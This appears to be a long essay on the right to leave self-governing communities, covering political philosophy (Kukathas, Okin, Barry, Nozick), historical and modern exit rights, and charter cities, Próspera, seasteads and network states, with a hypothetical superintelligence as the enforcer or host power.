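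The political philosopher Susan Moller Okin argues in *Mistresses of Their Own Destiny* (2002) that the right to leave helps women least in the communities where they need it most. Girls there often get less schooling than boys, marry young to husbands their families choose, and grow up believing that they should obey. Women also have less influence if they stay, because leaders listen to members who might plausibly leave. Fagan similarly concludes that some women effectively have no option to leave.

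In *Is feminism bad for multiculturalism?*, a reply to Okin's earlier work, Kukathas (2001) accepts that feminism conflicts with tolerating minority cultures. He thinks Okin has shown that some cultures harm women, but not that her values should therefore prevail over theirs. He also refuses to give these cultures any special rights or protections. In his view, whether a woman is free to leave does not depend on whether she has the abilities she needs to do so.

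#### Which costs count

Brian Barry's *Culture and Equality* (2001) takes a position between the two. Barry lets adults join communities as illiberal as they like, provided that they wouldn't lose too much by leaving, and he distinguishes three kinds of loss. A former believer may lose the hope of salvation, which no government can prevent. His old friends may stop visiting, which a government could forbid but shouldn't, because they are free to choose their company. Or the church may get him dismissed from an ordinary job, which it has no right to do.

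Kukathas replies that having a lot to lose by leaving doesn't make people unfree. If your employer raises your pay to keep you, you would lose more by leaving, but she has done nothing wrong. Baccarini and Perhat answer with the case of Meliha, who hates her life in a closed community but doesn't know that she could live differently. Even if she found out, she might not survive the journey, and she would arrive without the skills to support herself. They object that all her alternatives are miserable, and that her community's own practices have made them so.

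A pay rise makes staying more attractive without worsening your other options, whereas Meliha's community makes it harder for her to leave by making her less able to live anywhere else. An enforcer could test for this in adults who join a community by asking whether they are less able to live elsewhere than when they arrived. The test doesn't work for Meliha, who grew up there and so has no earlier life to compare.

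Barry's approach also needs some standard for a tolerable life outside, and a defender of Kukathas could say that any such standard belongs to a particular culture. Baccarini and Perhat reply that people everywhere fear much the same things, such as pain, hunger and imprisonment. They borrow Barry's example of the end of smallpox in India. Some critics regretted that the goddess Sittala Devi, who protected people from the disease, had lost her purpose. But people had worshipped her because they didn't want smallpox, which suggests they valued health as much as their doctors did.

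Kukathas's deeper reply is that other members have consciences too. They may sincerely believe that the dissenters are wrong and that the group must hold together, and respecting freedom of conscience includes letting people reject it as a value. Baccarini and Perhat ask why the majority's conscience doesn't then also entitle it to stop dissenters from leaving. This is the strongest argument against the formal reading, because it relies only on Kukathas's own premises. He can answer that stopping people from leaving is force and withholding information isn't. That distinction is reasonable for adults, who can ask questions of whomever they meet, but in a closed community other people decide what a child can find out.

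### Children

Nozick left the problem of children unsolved. He wrote that someone must make sure children know about the range of alternatives in the world, but that their community might think it important that they not learn about a sexually free community a hundred miles away.

Kukathas's theory puts almost no limit on what parents may do, a conclusion he admits is troubling. He denies that it entitles them to kill their children, but he accepts that communities in a liberal archipelago could practise female genital mutilation, and that children and other vulnerable people would be "at the mercy of their groups". He accepts this because he doesn't want a state to have the authority to decide what is morally right where people's ethical standards differ.

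*Two Constructions of Libertarianism* (2009), a longer version of Kukathas's essay on the two societies, adds reasons to doubt that a line is easy to draw. All parents restrict their children without asking for consent and teach them to want some things and be ashamed of others. Some circumcise their sons, and some refuse blood transfusions or vaccinations for their children. Communities also disagree about when childhood ends, so an enforcer that protected children would have to impose one answer on everyone.

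These are good reasons for caution, but they don't show that parents' authority should have almost no limit. Kukathas bases the authority of communities on freedom of conscience, but as Baccarini and Perhat object, his rule protects the parents' consciences while ignoring the people their children will become. All upbringing shapes children, but some of its effects are harder to undo than others. A woman who grew up thinking that music is sinful can change her mind at thirty, but she can't undo a mutilation her parents had done to her. An enforcer could forbid irreversible injuries and leave most of a child's education to the parents. This would still impose a value on parents who sincerely believe that the injury is a duty, but they could raise their children in their faith.

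Schooling is harder, because an education that prepares children for one way of life can leave them unable to live any other. In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), the US Supreme Court let Amish parents take their children out of school after the eighth grade, at about fourteen. Justice William Douglas objected that the court had weighed the parents' wishes without asking what the children wanted. Asking them would help those who already have doubts, but a child who has never met an engineer is unlikely to say she wants to become one.

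Intervening can also go badly. In April 2008 the Texas authorities removed more than 400 children from a polygamous sect's ranch after a report that men there were abusing under-age girls. The state's supreme court ruled that the authorities had not justified taking all the children, and the children went home. Three years later a jury convicted the sect's leader, Warren Jeffs, of sexually assaulting two girls. Some children had been in danger, but the authorities separated hundreds of others from their parents without showing that each of them was. An enforcer with much better information could avoid part of this mistake, but it would have to watch families closely to get that information.

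### Rights that nobody can sign away

Kukathas protects the right to leave but not the education or knowledge that people need to use it. In *Farewell to Westphalia*, Jarrad Hope and Peter Ludlow also protect the right to leave, but they think nobody may sign away knowledge or basic education, and members must keep enough resources to go, because the right depends on all of these. Their book is about online communities that run on blockchains, which are shared records that no single party controls, but their argument applies to communities of any kind.

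The rule about resources is stricter than it sounds. Suppose a programmer has spent twenty years in a community that pays her in its own currency, and has contributed to its pension scheme. If the currency is worthless elsewhere and the pension stops when she leaves, she is free to go but will be poor. Hope and Ludlow suggest that someone who wanted to live as a voluntary slave might first have to post a deposit large enough to pay for a new start.

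Communities would be allowed to defend themselves by keeping unwelcome information off their own networks, as long as members can look elsewhere, and by portraying the outside world as depraved. Hope and Ludlow think no neutral authority could decide what a balanced picture of the outside world would be. Someone could therefore have a right to knowledge and still hear mostly propaganda. Hope and Ludlow also consider a person who takes a pill that makes them incapable of learning about other ways of life. They find the case difficult, but lean towards saying that people should always be able to undo their past choices.

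They are least definite about children. They ask whether a community may stop a seventeen-year-old from exploring other communities, and at what age it must let her go, and conclude that each community will have to decide for itself. This undermines the rest of their scheme, because a community that wanted to keep its members ignorant could set the age very high. Education protects people's ability to leave only if they get it before they are old enough to claim it, so someone outside the community would have to limit how high it could set the age.

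The philosopher Michael Otsuka has proposed an archipelago with similar conditions. Even a religious dictatorship would have to teach its children enough to make an informed choice and to live well elsewhere. Baccarini and Perhat doubt that this arrangement could last. Communities that are easy to leave may lose members, so their leaders have a strong incentive to break the rule, and only a central power could stop them. They ask how the archipelago would then differ from a liberal state that allows wide variety.

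Hope and Ludlow offer some reassurance that strict communities can survive, since Hasidic Jews, Quakers and Mennonites have kept their ways of life while living among people with very different ones. But these groups live in countries whose laws protect people who leave. Their survival suggests that such communities can cope when someone else enforces the right to leave, though it gives no reason to think that their leaders would protect that right unprompted. Hope and Ludlow don't want a central authority to enforce it, and would leave such disputes for communities to settle among themselves, case by case.

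### What the enforcer would have to do

On the formal reading, the enforcer has few duties. It must open locked gates, stop people from dragging anyone back, and refuse to enforce promises to stay. It would still have to decide what counts as coercion, such as whether a man coerces his wife if he doesn't physically stop her from leaving but tells her that she will never see her children again if she goes. The enforcer must also find out who wants to leave. Kukathas forbids rescuers to search a community, but a superintelligence might be able to identify them from the outside, and it is unclear whether this would count as a search under his rule.

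On the effective reading, the enforcer can do part of the extra work without entering a community. It could offer transport, money and a place to live to anyone who reaches the boundary, which would have helped Meliha once she knew that she could go. Her community would lose some members, but its rules wouldn't change. However, Meliha has to learn about the offer while she is still inside. The enforcer would need some way to speak to every member, and it would have to make sure that children learn enough to understand what it told them. This would be a serious intrusion on a community that believes in isolation.

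An enforcer could try to avoid the intrusion by predicting what each member would do if she knew more, and approaching only those who would leave. But it would then be acting on what people would want if they were better informed, which dissenters from an idealized-value order have refused. Fatima, for example, is content and may not know that she can leave. The enforcer would overrule her if it removed her because it predicted that she would leave, and it would make the choice for her if it predicted that she would stay and told her nothing. To respect the decision she makes now, it would have to tell her that she can leave and accept her answer.

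## Does a world of sovereign states protect the right to leave?

The world already contains something like Kukathas's archipelago. Nearly 200 states make their own rules, people can in principle move between them, and no authority above them can open a border. This is an imperfect test of his model, because few people choose their state and states are far bigger than the communities he has in mind. But rulers have been promising people a right to leave for almost five centuries, so there is a long record of what happens to that right without a global enforcer.

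### Leaving for the sake of religion

The Holy Roman Empire consisted of hundreds of territories in central Europe, whose princes and cities owed a loose allegiance to an emperor. During the Reformation, its princes claimed the right to decide their subjects' religion. Selig's *The Idea and Practice of the Ius Emigrandi* shows that they realized almost at once that they would have to let dissenters leave to avoid unrest and perhaps civil war. Martin Luther supported the right to leave for a similar reason, since he thought Christians should emigrate from a hostile ruler's land rather than resist him.

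In 1555, the Peace of Augsburg gave Catholics and Lutherans a permanent right to leave with their families and sell their property "after having paid a reasonable sum for freedom from servile obligations", along with any taxes they owed (German History Intersections, *Ius emigrandi of the Religious Peace of Augsburg (1555)*). Lords kept their customary right to charge serfs for their release, so in practice a serf's departure depended on the lord. The Peace allowed only customary charges, but Selig writes that in 1556 the bishop of Würzburg ordered a new tax on all subjects who moved to another ruler's lands.

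The Peace of Westphalia, a pair of treaties that ended the Thirty Years' War in 1648, was more generous. According to the translation in German History in Documents and Images, people who had practised their faith in a territory in 1624 could go on doing so. Rulers had to tolerate other Catholic and Protestant dissenters, who could worship at home and send their children to schools of their own faith elsewhere. Anyone who left, by choice or on their lord's orders, could sell their property or have relatives manage it, and could return without a passport to deal with it.

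In *Osnabrückischer Friedens-Schluß*, an old German text of the treaty with Sweden, a lord had to allow at least five years for dissenters already living in his territory to leave, and at least three for people who changed their religion later. He could not refuse them certificates of their birth, trade and good conduct, or charge them an excessive departure tax. A weaver might need those certificates before a guild in another town would admit him, so the negotiators were protecting effective as well as formal exit. But the treaty covered only Catholics, Lutherans and Calvinists, and the emperor exempted most of his Austrian lands from its toleration provisions.

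Enforcement was weak. Selig finds that eighteenth-century rulers paid only lip service to the right, because they believed that a large population made a state rich and powerful. In 1723 one of the emperor's courts ruled that abolishing the right was contrary to German liberty, but it could not make the king of Prussia comply. In 1768 the emperor himself issued a decree against emigration, which shows that an enforcer can also lose interest in defending a right.

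### Did Westphalia create sovereign states?

*Farewell to Westphalia* takes its title from the traditional view of the 1648 Peace of Westphalia. Hope and Ludlow write that the treaties made sovereign nation states a permanent fixture, and that the parties agreed to treat each state's internal affairs as its own business. On this view, Westphalia created the present world, in which no one may force a government to let its people leave.

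Many historians now reject this account. Shine (2016), in *Treaties and Turning Points*, calls it a myth and traces it to an influential article by the legal scholar Leo Gross. According to Oxford University Press's *The non-Westphalian peace* (2014), the treaties do not mention state sovereignty as a principle of international order. The clauses that later scholars read that way concerned the internal constitution of the Empire, and they mostly confirmed rights that its princes already had. Some scholars date the system of sovereign states to the nineteenth century. The year 1648 is a reasonable symbol of the transition still under way in the mid-seventeenth century, but the order that followed took shape over later decades.

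The treaties also made France and Sweden guarantors of the settlement, including its provisions for the Empire's constitution, as Duck of Minerva's *The Myth of Westphalia* points out. The early right to leave therefore existed within an order that had an emperor, imperial courts and foreign guarantors. Selig's history suggests that this right weakened as individual rulers became strong enough to ignore them.

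### The modern law

Article 13 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the United Nations adopted in 1948, gives everyone the right to leave any country, "including his own", for any reason, and to return to their own country. The Declaration is not a treaty, but the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights is, and more than 170 states have joined it. Article 12 of the Covenant repeats the right to leave. States may restrict it only by law, where necessary to protect national security, public order, public health or morals, or other people's rights and freedoms, and only in ways consistent with the rest of the Covenant. For example, a court may keep a murder suspect from leaving before trial.

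These exceptions are wide enough for a government to abuse. In 1999 the UN Human Rights Committee, a body of experts that monitors the Covenant, held that a restriction must be proportionate to its purpose, and it criticised practices such as refusing people passports or charging them excessive fees. But the committee can't compel a government to obey, and it can hear complaints from individuals only against states that have agreed to let it.

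Neither document obliges any other country to let the person in. Article 14 of the Declaration includes a right "to seek and to enjoy" asylum from persecution. The draft also included a right to be granted asylum, but the delegates removed it after a British proposal. The 1951 Refugee Convention forbids states to send refugees back to places where they would be in danger, which mainly helps people who have already arrived. In 1993 the US Supreme Court ruled that this did not protect Haitians stopped at sea by the coast guard, so the government could return them to Haiti without asking whether they were refugees.

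### East Germany

East Germans could live and work in West Germany as soon as they arrived, because it regarded them as its own citizens. About 2.7 million people, roughly one in seven of the population, left East Germany between its founding in 1949 and August 1961. Many of them went through Berlin, where they could cross from the Soviet sector to the western ones on foot or by train. The East German government then built the Berlin Wall, where at least 140 people died. East Germany ratified the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights in 1973, but its guards went on shooting people who tried to cross.

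East Germany also sold permission to leave. From the 1960s West Germany paid more than 3 billion marks for the release of nearly 34,000 political prisoners, most of whom moved west. The payments freed people who had no legal remedy, but they also gave the East German government a financial reason to keep making political arrests.

Hirschman, who had introduced the terms exit and voice in 1970, returned to them in *Exit, Voice, and the Fate of the German Democratic Republic* (1993). He had first expected exit to weaken voice, because people who can leave have less reason to protest, and those who do leave are often the ones who would have protested most. He thought this described East Germany well until 1988. Poles, Hungarians and Czechs had no second homeland to move to, and they challenged their governments repeatedly. East Germans rarely did after a failed uprising in 1953, partly because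 so many of the discontented had left or hoped to.

In 1989 exit and voice strengthened each other instead. That September Hungary set aside an agreement to stop East Germans from crossing into Austria and let them through, and thousands more crowded into the West German embassy in Prague. People who had planned to leave privately became part of a public crowd. In Leipzig some demonstrators shouted "We want out", while others answered "We're staying here" and demanded reform. Hirschman argues that the departures alarmed even loyal citizens, who then spoke up. The protests grew, and the government opened the Wall on 9 November. About 340,000 people moved to West Germany that year.

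The earlier decades are a warning for opt-out designs. If everyone who dislikes an idealized-value order can easily leave it, the order may lose the people most likely to notice its mistakes and complain about them. The sixteenth-century princes would have seen this as an advantage, and so might a superintelligence that aimed for a quiet society. The order would need another way to hear from its critics, though this isn't a reason to stop anyone from leaving.

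After Germany reunited, its courts convicted border guards and political leaders for the killings. In 2001 the European Court of Human Rights upheld convictions of former leaders, partly because East Germany had accepted the Covenant. The courts enforced the right to leave only after the state that violated it had ceased to exist.

### Trade as a means of pressure

The Soviet Union also ratified the Covenant in 1973. It let few people emigrate, and those who applied often lost their jobs. Officials rejected many applicants by saying they knew state secrets, and no outside judge could overrule this use of the security exception. In 1972 the government began to charge emigrants for their higher education, and the fee could amount to years of salary.

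The US Congress responded with the Jackson–Vanik amendment, part of the Trade Act of 1974. It denied normal trade status to communist countries that restricted emigration or charged more than a nominal fee for it, though the president could grant a waiver. The Soviet government stopped collecting the education tax in 1973, while Congress was still debating the amendment. But after the amendment became law, the Soviet government rejected the trade agreement. About 35,000 Jews left the Soviet Union in 1973, but only about 13,000 left in 1975. The number rose to about 51,000 in 1979, then fell to about 1,000 a year by the mid-1980s, before Mikhail Gorbachev relaxed the rules.

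Soviet emigration seems to have changed more with relations between the two countries than with the amendment. It rose while the superpowers were negotiating over arms and fell after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Romania provides better evidence that this kind of pressure can work. It already had normal trade status in 1982, when it introduced its own education tax on emigrants. The United States threatened to withdraw the status, and Romania dropped the tax the next year. Trade sanctions apparently work best against a government that has something to lose and doesn't regard emigration as a threat to its survival.

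The Soviet case also showed that the right to leave does little on its own. In 1989, when the Soviet Union was finally letting large numbers of people leave, the United States limited how many Soviet refugees it would take. Most Jewish emigrants then went to Israel, which admits Jews by law.

### North Korea

North Korea makes it a crime to leave without permission and imprisons people who try. It joined the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights in 1981 and announced its withdrawal in 1997, but the UN replied that the Covenant has no provision for withdrawal. North Korea therefore still has a legal duty to let its people leave.

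About 34,000 North Koreans have reached South Korea, which regards them as its citizens, as West Germany regarded East Germans. Most travelled through China because the border between the two Koreas is heavily guarded. China has joined the Refugee Convention but treats them as illegal economic migrants and sends back those it catches. Arrivals in the South peaked at 2,914 in 2009, fell to 63 in 2021 after North Korea had sealed its border against Covid-19, and were 236 in 2024.

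In 2014 a UN commission of inquiry found that North Korea was committing crimes against humanity and recommended that the Security Council refer the case to the International Criminal Court. The council has never done so. China and Russia can each veto a referral, and North Korea has nuclear weapons, so no outside power is likely to force the border open. An enforcer of the right to leave would have to be stronger than every state it might need to confront.

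### How many people want to move but can't?

UN DESA's *International Migrant Stock 2024* (2025), the UN's latest global count, puts the number of international migrants at 304 million in 2024, up from 154 million in 1990. That is about 3.7 per cent of the world's population, according to ReliefWeb's summary of the *World Migration Report 2026*. These figures include everyone who has moved, from refugees to bankers, but leave out people who tried to move but could not.

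In 2025 Gallup asked over 144,000 adults in 140 countries whether they would move abroad permanently if they had the opportunity, and 15 per cent said yes, according to NextShark's *Fewer migrants see America as their future amid tougher US immigration policies*. Gallup estimates that this represents 900 million people, about three times the number of existing migrants.

Borders hold back fewer than the 900 million people who told pollsters they would like to move abroad. Saying yes to a pollster doesn't commit anyone to moving, and many of those who did would stay for their families or couldn't afford the journey. The International Organization for Migration examined Gallup's answers from 2010 to 2015 and found that only about 66 million adults were planning to move within a year, and about 23 million were making preparations. Some of them would have managed to move.

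Visa applications are better evidence that entry rules stop people. The United States ran an annual lottery for up to 55,000 immigrant visas, open to people from countries that send it few migrants. More than 14 million people entered the lottery for 2019. Entering was free and easy, so some entrants might have changed their minds, but the count also excludes everyone from ineligible countries. No survey has established how many people worldwide would move now if another country admitted them. The number is very probably in the tens of millions and could be much larger.

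### Locked in and locked out

Ramsahoye calls people locked in if they can't leave their own community, and locked out if other communities won't admit them. East Germany, the Soviet Union and North Korea locked people in. Most of the people who lost the American lottery were locked out, since their own governments would have let them go.

Being refused entry elsewhere can endanger people as much as being forbidden to leave. In the 1930s Nazi Germany pressed Jews to emigrate while taking much of their property. Delegates from 32 countries met at Évian in France in 1938 to discuss the refugees, and nearly all of those countries declined to admit many more. The next year Cuba turned away almost all of the 937 passengers on the *St. Louis*, most of them Jewish refugees, and the United States refused to take them. The ship returned to Europe, where 254 of the passengers later died in the Holocaust.

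A state that demands free emigration may not want to admit the emigrants. When President Carter raised emigration with the Chinese leader Deng Xiaoping in 1979, Deng, by American accounts, offered to send him ten million people. States that don't want migrants sometimes pay others to hold them back. Since 2017 Italy and the European Union have equipped and trained the Libyan coast guard, which intercepts people at sea and returns them to Libya, where many end up in abusive detention centres. These people are kept from leaving because richer countries don't want to let them in. The *World Migration Report* says that closing legal routes moves migration onto more dangerous ones without ending it.

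Philosophers disagree about whether the right to leave should come with a duty to admit. Michael Walzer, in *Spheres of Justice* (1983), defends treating the two differently because a community that controls who enters is protecting a common life, while one that stops its members from leaving replaces commitment with coercion. David Miller compares emigration to marriage, since a right to marry doesn't oblige anyone to marry you. But someone who never marries can still have a good life. A person can't leave one country without entering another, because nearly all habitable land belongs to a state. Miller's comparison therefore works only for people whom at least one tolerable country will accept.

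In *Aliens and Citizens* (1987), Joseph Carens argues that a minimal state like Nozick's would have no right to close its borders. Its territory isn't the citizens' collective property, so the state can't rightfully stop a farmer from hiring a foreigner. But Nozick allows communities to turn people away. If such communities owned all the land, someone they all rejected could have the right to leave but nowhere to go.

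An enforcer that only kept people from being trapped would have helped East Germans, whom West Germany was ready to take, and would help North Koreans, whom South Korea is ready to take. It would not have helped the passengers of the *St. Louis*, whom Cuba and the United States turned away. To help them, it would have to force a community to accept newcomers or keep a place of its own open to anyone. The same problem could arise if many AI systems enforced the rules together, since each might keep outsiders out of its own community. Forcing a community to accept people overrides the freedom of association on which Kukathas builds his theory. Keeping a place open avoids that but requires land, which today has to come from an existing state.

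## Do charter cities, seasteads and network states escape their host power?

People who want a place of their own have asked governments for land, planned homes on the open sea, and founded communities online, hoping to acquire territory later. All of them have had to deal with a host power, the state or other authority whose tolerance a self-governing territory depends on. People who opted out of an idealized-value order would have a host power too, because their community would last only as long as the superintelligence allowed it. Most of these projects are small and less than twenty years old, but several hosts have already changed their minds, so there is some evidence about which protections help.

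### Charter cities

In 2009 the American economist Paul Romer proposed that poor countries create charter cities. A government would set aside empty land and adopt a charter with the basic rules for a new city there, and only people who chose to move in would live under it. Romer expected investors and migrants to distrust governments that had broken promises, so he wanted a richer country, such as Canada, to sign a treaty with the host and act as guarantor, perhaps by running the city's courts and police. His inspiration was Hong Kong, which grew rich under British rule while mainland China stayed poor.

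A charter city gets its autonomy from the host's law, which the host could repeal. A guarantor state makes repeal less attractive, because the host would also be breaking a treaty with that state.

In 2008 Romer found a willing host for a charter city in Marc Ravalomanana, the president of Madagascar. That November the press reported that the South Korean company Daewoo Logistics was negotiating a 99-year lease on 1.3 million hectares of Malagasy farmland, about half of the country's arable land. Opponents accused the president of selling their ancestors' land. In March 2009 he lost power to Andry Rajoelina, who had the support of much of the army, and the new government cancelled the lease. The charter city, which had depended on the president's word and had no guarantor, went no further.

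The Honduran Congress went further in 2011 by amending the constitution to allow self-governing regions based on Romer's plan, and opponents responded with more than 50 legal challenges, according to Tercera Información's *Honduras* (2026), a history written from the opponents' side. No country agreed to be the guarantor. Romer withdrew in 2012 after learning that the government had made an agreement with a developer without telling the oversight commission he was supposed to chair.

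That October the Supreme Court ruled that the regions violated the constitution. Two months later Congress dismissed the four judges in the court's five-member constitutional chamber who had opposed the project. In January 2013 it amended the constitution again to allow very similar zones. Opponents of the new zones remembered that Congress had made them possible by dismissing judges who opposed the earlier project.

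### Próspera

The new zones, called Zones for Employment and Economic Development (ZEDEs, from their Spanish initials), could have their own taxes, customs, courts, labour rules and police. A government-appointed committee supervised them. Under this special-zone model, the host's statute creates the autonomy and no foreign state guarantees it.

Próspera, the best known of the zones, opened on the Caribbean island of Roatán in 2020. An American company, Honduras Próspera, promotes it, with backing from funds linked to the investors Peter Thiel and Sam Altman. Residents join by signing a contract, which makes Próspera one of the closest real approximations to Nozick's communities. They elect some members of its council, but the company appoints four of the nine and decisions need six votes, so the company can block any decision. People in the neighboring fishing village of Crawfish Rock signed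 no contract, and many feared that the zone would one day take their land.

Próspera had several legal protections. The constitution authorised the zones, and Congress can amend it only by two-thirds votes in two successive annual sessions. Honduras Próspera also had a legal stability agreement with the state, which took effect in March 2021. The Pacific Research Institute's *Free cities in Honduras under attack by left-wing regime*, which defends the zones, describes this protection as a 50-year guarantee. CAFTA-DR, a trade agreement between the United States, the Dominican Republic and five Central American countries, also lets foreign investors bring claims against a government before international arbitrators.

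#### The repeal and the ruling

Xiomara Castro won the presidency in November 2021 after promising to abolish the zones, and in April 2022 Congress unanimously repealed the law that governed them. It also voted to remove them from the constitution, but it never held the second vote that the change required. For more than two years the constitution still allowed the zones although no law governed them. Próspera kept operating, relying on its stability agreement.

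In September 2024 a majority of Honduras's Supreme Court ruled the zones unconstitutional. Stabroek News' *Honduras top court declares self-governing ZEDE zones unconstitutional* (2024) reports that they violated constitutional articles that Congress has no power to amend. The ruling prohibited new zones. A court spokesman said it implied the existing ones were illegal too, but that the court would have to explain what should happen to them.

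Wolters Kluwer's *A Local Remedies Pitfall Avoided—for Now* notes that the court also held that the zones had been unconstitutional from the beginning. Before the final ruling, Próspera's *Honduran Supreme Court to Decide between Vindicating the Rule of Law* had appealed to the Honduran doctrine of acquired rights, by which a new law can't take away rights that people already hold. The ruling was worse for Próspera than a repeal because, if the zone law was never valid, nobody acquired any rights under it.

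Honduras Próspera's *Claimants' Memorial on the Merits* (2025) calls the court that made this ruling "stacked". Congress had chosen a new court in 2023, after Castro took office. But opponents of the zones could have made the same complaint about the court after Congress replaced its judges in 2012. The constitution offered little protection to either side while Congress could change the judges who interpreted it.

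#### The arbitration

In December 2022, Honduras Próspera and two affiliated companies filed a claim against Honduras at the International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes (ICSID), a World Bank body that organises arbitration between investors and states. They demanded up to $10.8 billion, about two-thirds of the government's annual budget at the time. IISD's *Honduras Rejoins ICSID, Deepening Exposure to Multi-Billion Dollar Claims* (2026) still gave that figure in April 2026, but Mealey's *Honduras' Bid To Bifurcate $1.6B Island City Arbitration Denied By Tribunal* (2026) reported the same month that the investors "now seek $1.6 billion". They have probably reduced their claim, although critics of the case continue to cite the larger sum.

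Honduras first argued that the investors should have gone to its own courts. The tribunal rejected this objection in its *Decision on Preliminary Objections under Article 10.20.5 of CAFTA-DR* (2025). Honduras then asked the tribunal to decide whether it had jurisdiction before hearing the rest of the case. The tribunal refused in *Procedural Order No 6* (2026) because it thought the questions were too closely connected. It has not yet ruled on the merits.

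Honduras left ICSID in 2024, but a state can't end a pending case by leaving. The Supreme Court's ruling doesn't defeat the claim either, because under international law a state can't use its own constitution to justify breaching a treaty. The treaty therefore gave the company a protection that Honduras couldn't remove by itself.

But the protection is mainly financial. Under CAFTA-DR, arbitrators can award compensation or order the return of property, though the government may pay instead of returning it. They can't order Honduras to let Próspera govern itself. The claim also belongs to the investors. Suppose a nurse moved to Próspera from Tegucigalpa because she preferred its rules, and rents a flat there. If the zone closes, the company may receive more than a billion dollars, while she has no claim under the treaty and has to live under the rules she left. Nozick hoped that compensation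 would help people whose community changed after they joined, but it can't restore a way of life that no other community offers.

#### The position in late 2026

Nasry Asfura, a conservative, succeeded Castro in January 2026 and reversed her policy on arbitration. He signed the ICSID convention in March, and LatinNews' *In brief* (2026) reported its ratification in July. Proceso Digital's *Blindadas futuras inversiones, tras vigencia del retorno de Honduras al CIADI* (2026) reported on 16 August that Honduras's membership was back in force.

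On 17 July the Honduran president's economic development minister signed an agreement with Próspera's technical secretary, Jorge Colindres. In *Próspera*, an editorial for a Honduran radio station, Pineda (2026) says the agreement recognises the zone as a go-between with international investors, and asks why the president is legitimising something the Supreme Court has declared unconstitutional. Próspera was also still attracting business. That month La Prensa's *Próspera firma alianza con empresa alemana y anuncia proyectos de innovación* (2026) reported a biotechnology collaboration with a subsidiary of the German company Merck KGaA.

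Other state bodies were less friendly. In September Próspera appointed its own civil prosecutor. Dagoberto Aspra, who heads the office that represents the state in court, considered the appointment contrary to Honduran law and was preparing to act (Lopez 2026, *PGR no descarta acudir a tribunales por nombramiento de fiscal en ZEDE*). Within days his office had filed a complaint against two people linked to Próspera, which responded by proposing talks (El Heraldo 2026, *Próspera propone diálogo con instituciones hondureñas tras denuncia de la PGR*). The director of the National Anti-Corruption Council had already asked for a dialogue because the 2024 ruling had left matters unresolved (Ortega 2026, *CNA pide mesa de diálogo para resolver situación de las Zede*).

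Próspera is open for business, though Cruz (2026) writes in *Investing in Honduras as a Foreigner 2026* that the zones "remain legally void". Próspera warns residents and investors of possible expropriation, violence and damage to property. The Honduran government could probably close the zone within days but has never used force to do so. The arbitration claim is one likely reason, since closing the zone could increase what Honduras owes. Elections also helped Próspera, because the government most hostile to it held office for only four years.

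### Seasteads

Supporters of seasteads, which are permanent homes at sea, hope to escape host powers altogether. The Seasteading Institute, which Patri Friedman and Wayne Gramlich founded in California in 2008 with money from Thiel, hopes that many floating communities will try different forms of government. People who disliked one community could tow their house to another.

The law of the sea offers seasteads less freedom than it seems to. A coastal state has sovereignty over the sea up to 12 nautical miles from its shore, and the sole right to authorise artificial islands and many other structures up to 200 nautical miles (370 kilometres). Beyond that are the high seas, which no state may claim. But a ship there has to sail under some state's flag, and that state's law applies on board. Any navy may board a ship without nationality. Lawyers disagree about whether a stationary platform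 counts as a ship.

A seastead on the high seas would therefore answer to a flag state instead of a coastal state. This could still be an improvement, because some flag states impose few rules on the ships they register and an owner can move to another registry. However, the flag state could cancel the registration, and a powerful state could pressure it to do so. Nobody has yet established a permanent community on the high seas, where storms and distance from land make building very expensive.

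To reduce costs, the Seasteading Institute turned to the calm lagoons of French Polynesia. In January 2017 it signed a memorandum with the territory's government, which agreed to study a special legal framework for floating islands. Many residents objected that rich foreigners would avoid taxes and occupy waters where local people fish. As the 2018 elections approached, the government distanced itself from the project and said the memorandum had expired and was never binding. Any later agreement would also have depended on France, which is sovereign there. The project had no legal protection and ended before anyone built anything.

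In early 2019 Chad Elwartowski, an American, and his Thai partner, Supranee Thepdet, moved into a small floating cabin off Phuket. The cabin was just outside Thailand's territorial sea but well inside its 200-mile exclusive economic zone, and no state claimed it. The couple said they were in international waters. Thai officials accused them of threatening the country's independence, an offence that can carry the death penalty. The couple fled before the navy came to tow the cabin away. Their claim to be outside Thailand's authority provoked this response, even though two people on a platform could hardly have threatened the country.

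The Principality of Sealand has lasted since 1967, when Roy Bates, a former British army major, occupied a wartime gun platform off the English coast and declared it independent. In 1968 a court ruled that it couldn't try him for firing shots from the platform, because it lay outside Britain's territorial waters, which then extended only three miles. Britain extended them to 12 miles in 1987, which took in Sealand, but has never evicted the Bates family. No state recognises the principality. It has probably survived because it is tiny and removing it would embarrass Britain for little benefit. The builder of Rose Island, a platform in the Adriatic, also declared independence in 1968, and the Italian navy blew it up within a year.

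### Network states and freedom cities

In *The Network State* (2022), the technology investor Balaji Srinivasan proposes that founders reverse the usual order and begin with an online community whose members share a strong moral commitment and can act together. The members would then buy houses, apartment blocks and eventually towns in different countries, connect them through the internet, and publish a running count of their population, income and land. Once the community was large enough, they would ask existing states to recognise it.

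Until other states recognise it, a network state has no autonomy. A member who rents a flat in Lisbon lives under Portuguese law, whatever the community has decided. Recognition is hard to get. Somaliland declared independence in 1991 and has its own government, currency and army, but no UN member recognised it until Israel did in December 2025.

A network state has an advantage over Próspera because its members live under many governments, and no single government can end it. If Portugal expelled the community, the members in Brazil and Japan could carry on. Like religious minorities spread across many countries, the community is hard to destroy, but only because it doesn't claim to replace any government's law. The blockchain communities in Hope and Ludlow's *Farewell to Westphalia* have the same strength and limitation. They can run courts for disputes that members bring voluntarily, but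 they can't protect a member from the police.

The communities that Srinivasan's idea has inspired are still at an early stage:

- **Network School.** Srinivasan opened it in September 2024 in a hotel in Forest City, a largely empty development in Malaysia, near Singapore. Members pay monthly for a room and spend their time on classes, exercise and building companies. Malaysia could end it by refusing them visas, and the owner of the building could refuse to renew the lease. It is safe mainly because a half-empty city benefits from residents who spend money.
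- **Praxis.** This American company recruited members online before it had any land. In 2024 it announced 525 million dollars of financing, which it could draw on only as it met certain milestones. Its founders had considered the Mediterranean and Greenland, and in 2025 they proposed a city near a space-force base in California. Such a city would be under both Californian and federal law. Until it has a site, no host can close it, but it also has no autonomy for a host to take away.
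- **Freedom cities.** In 2023 Donald Trump, then a candidate for president, proposed building up to ten new cities on federal land. People involved with Próspera later joined a campaign for cities with exemptions from federal regulations. Congress had passed no law to create them by the end of 2025.

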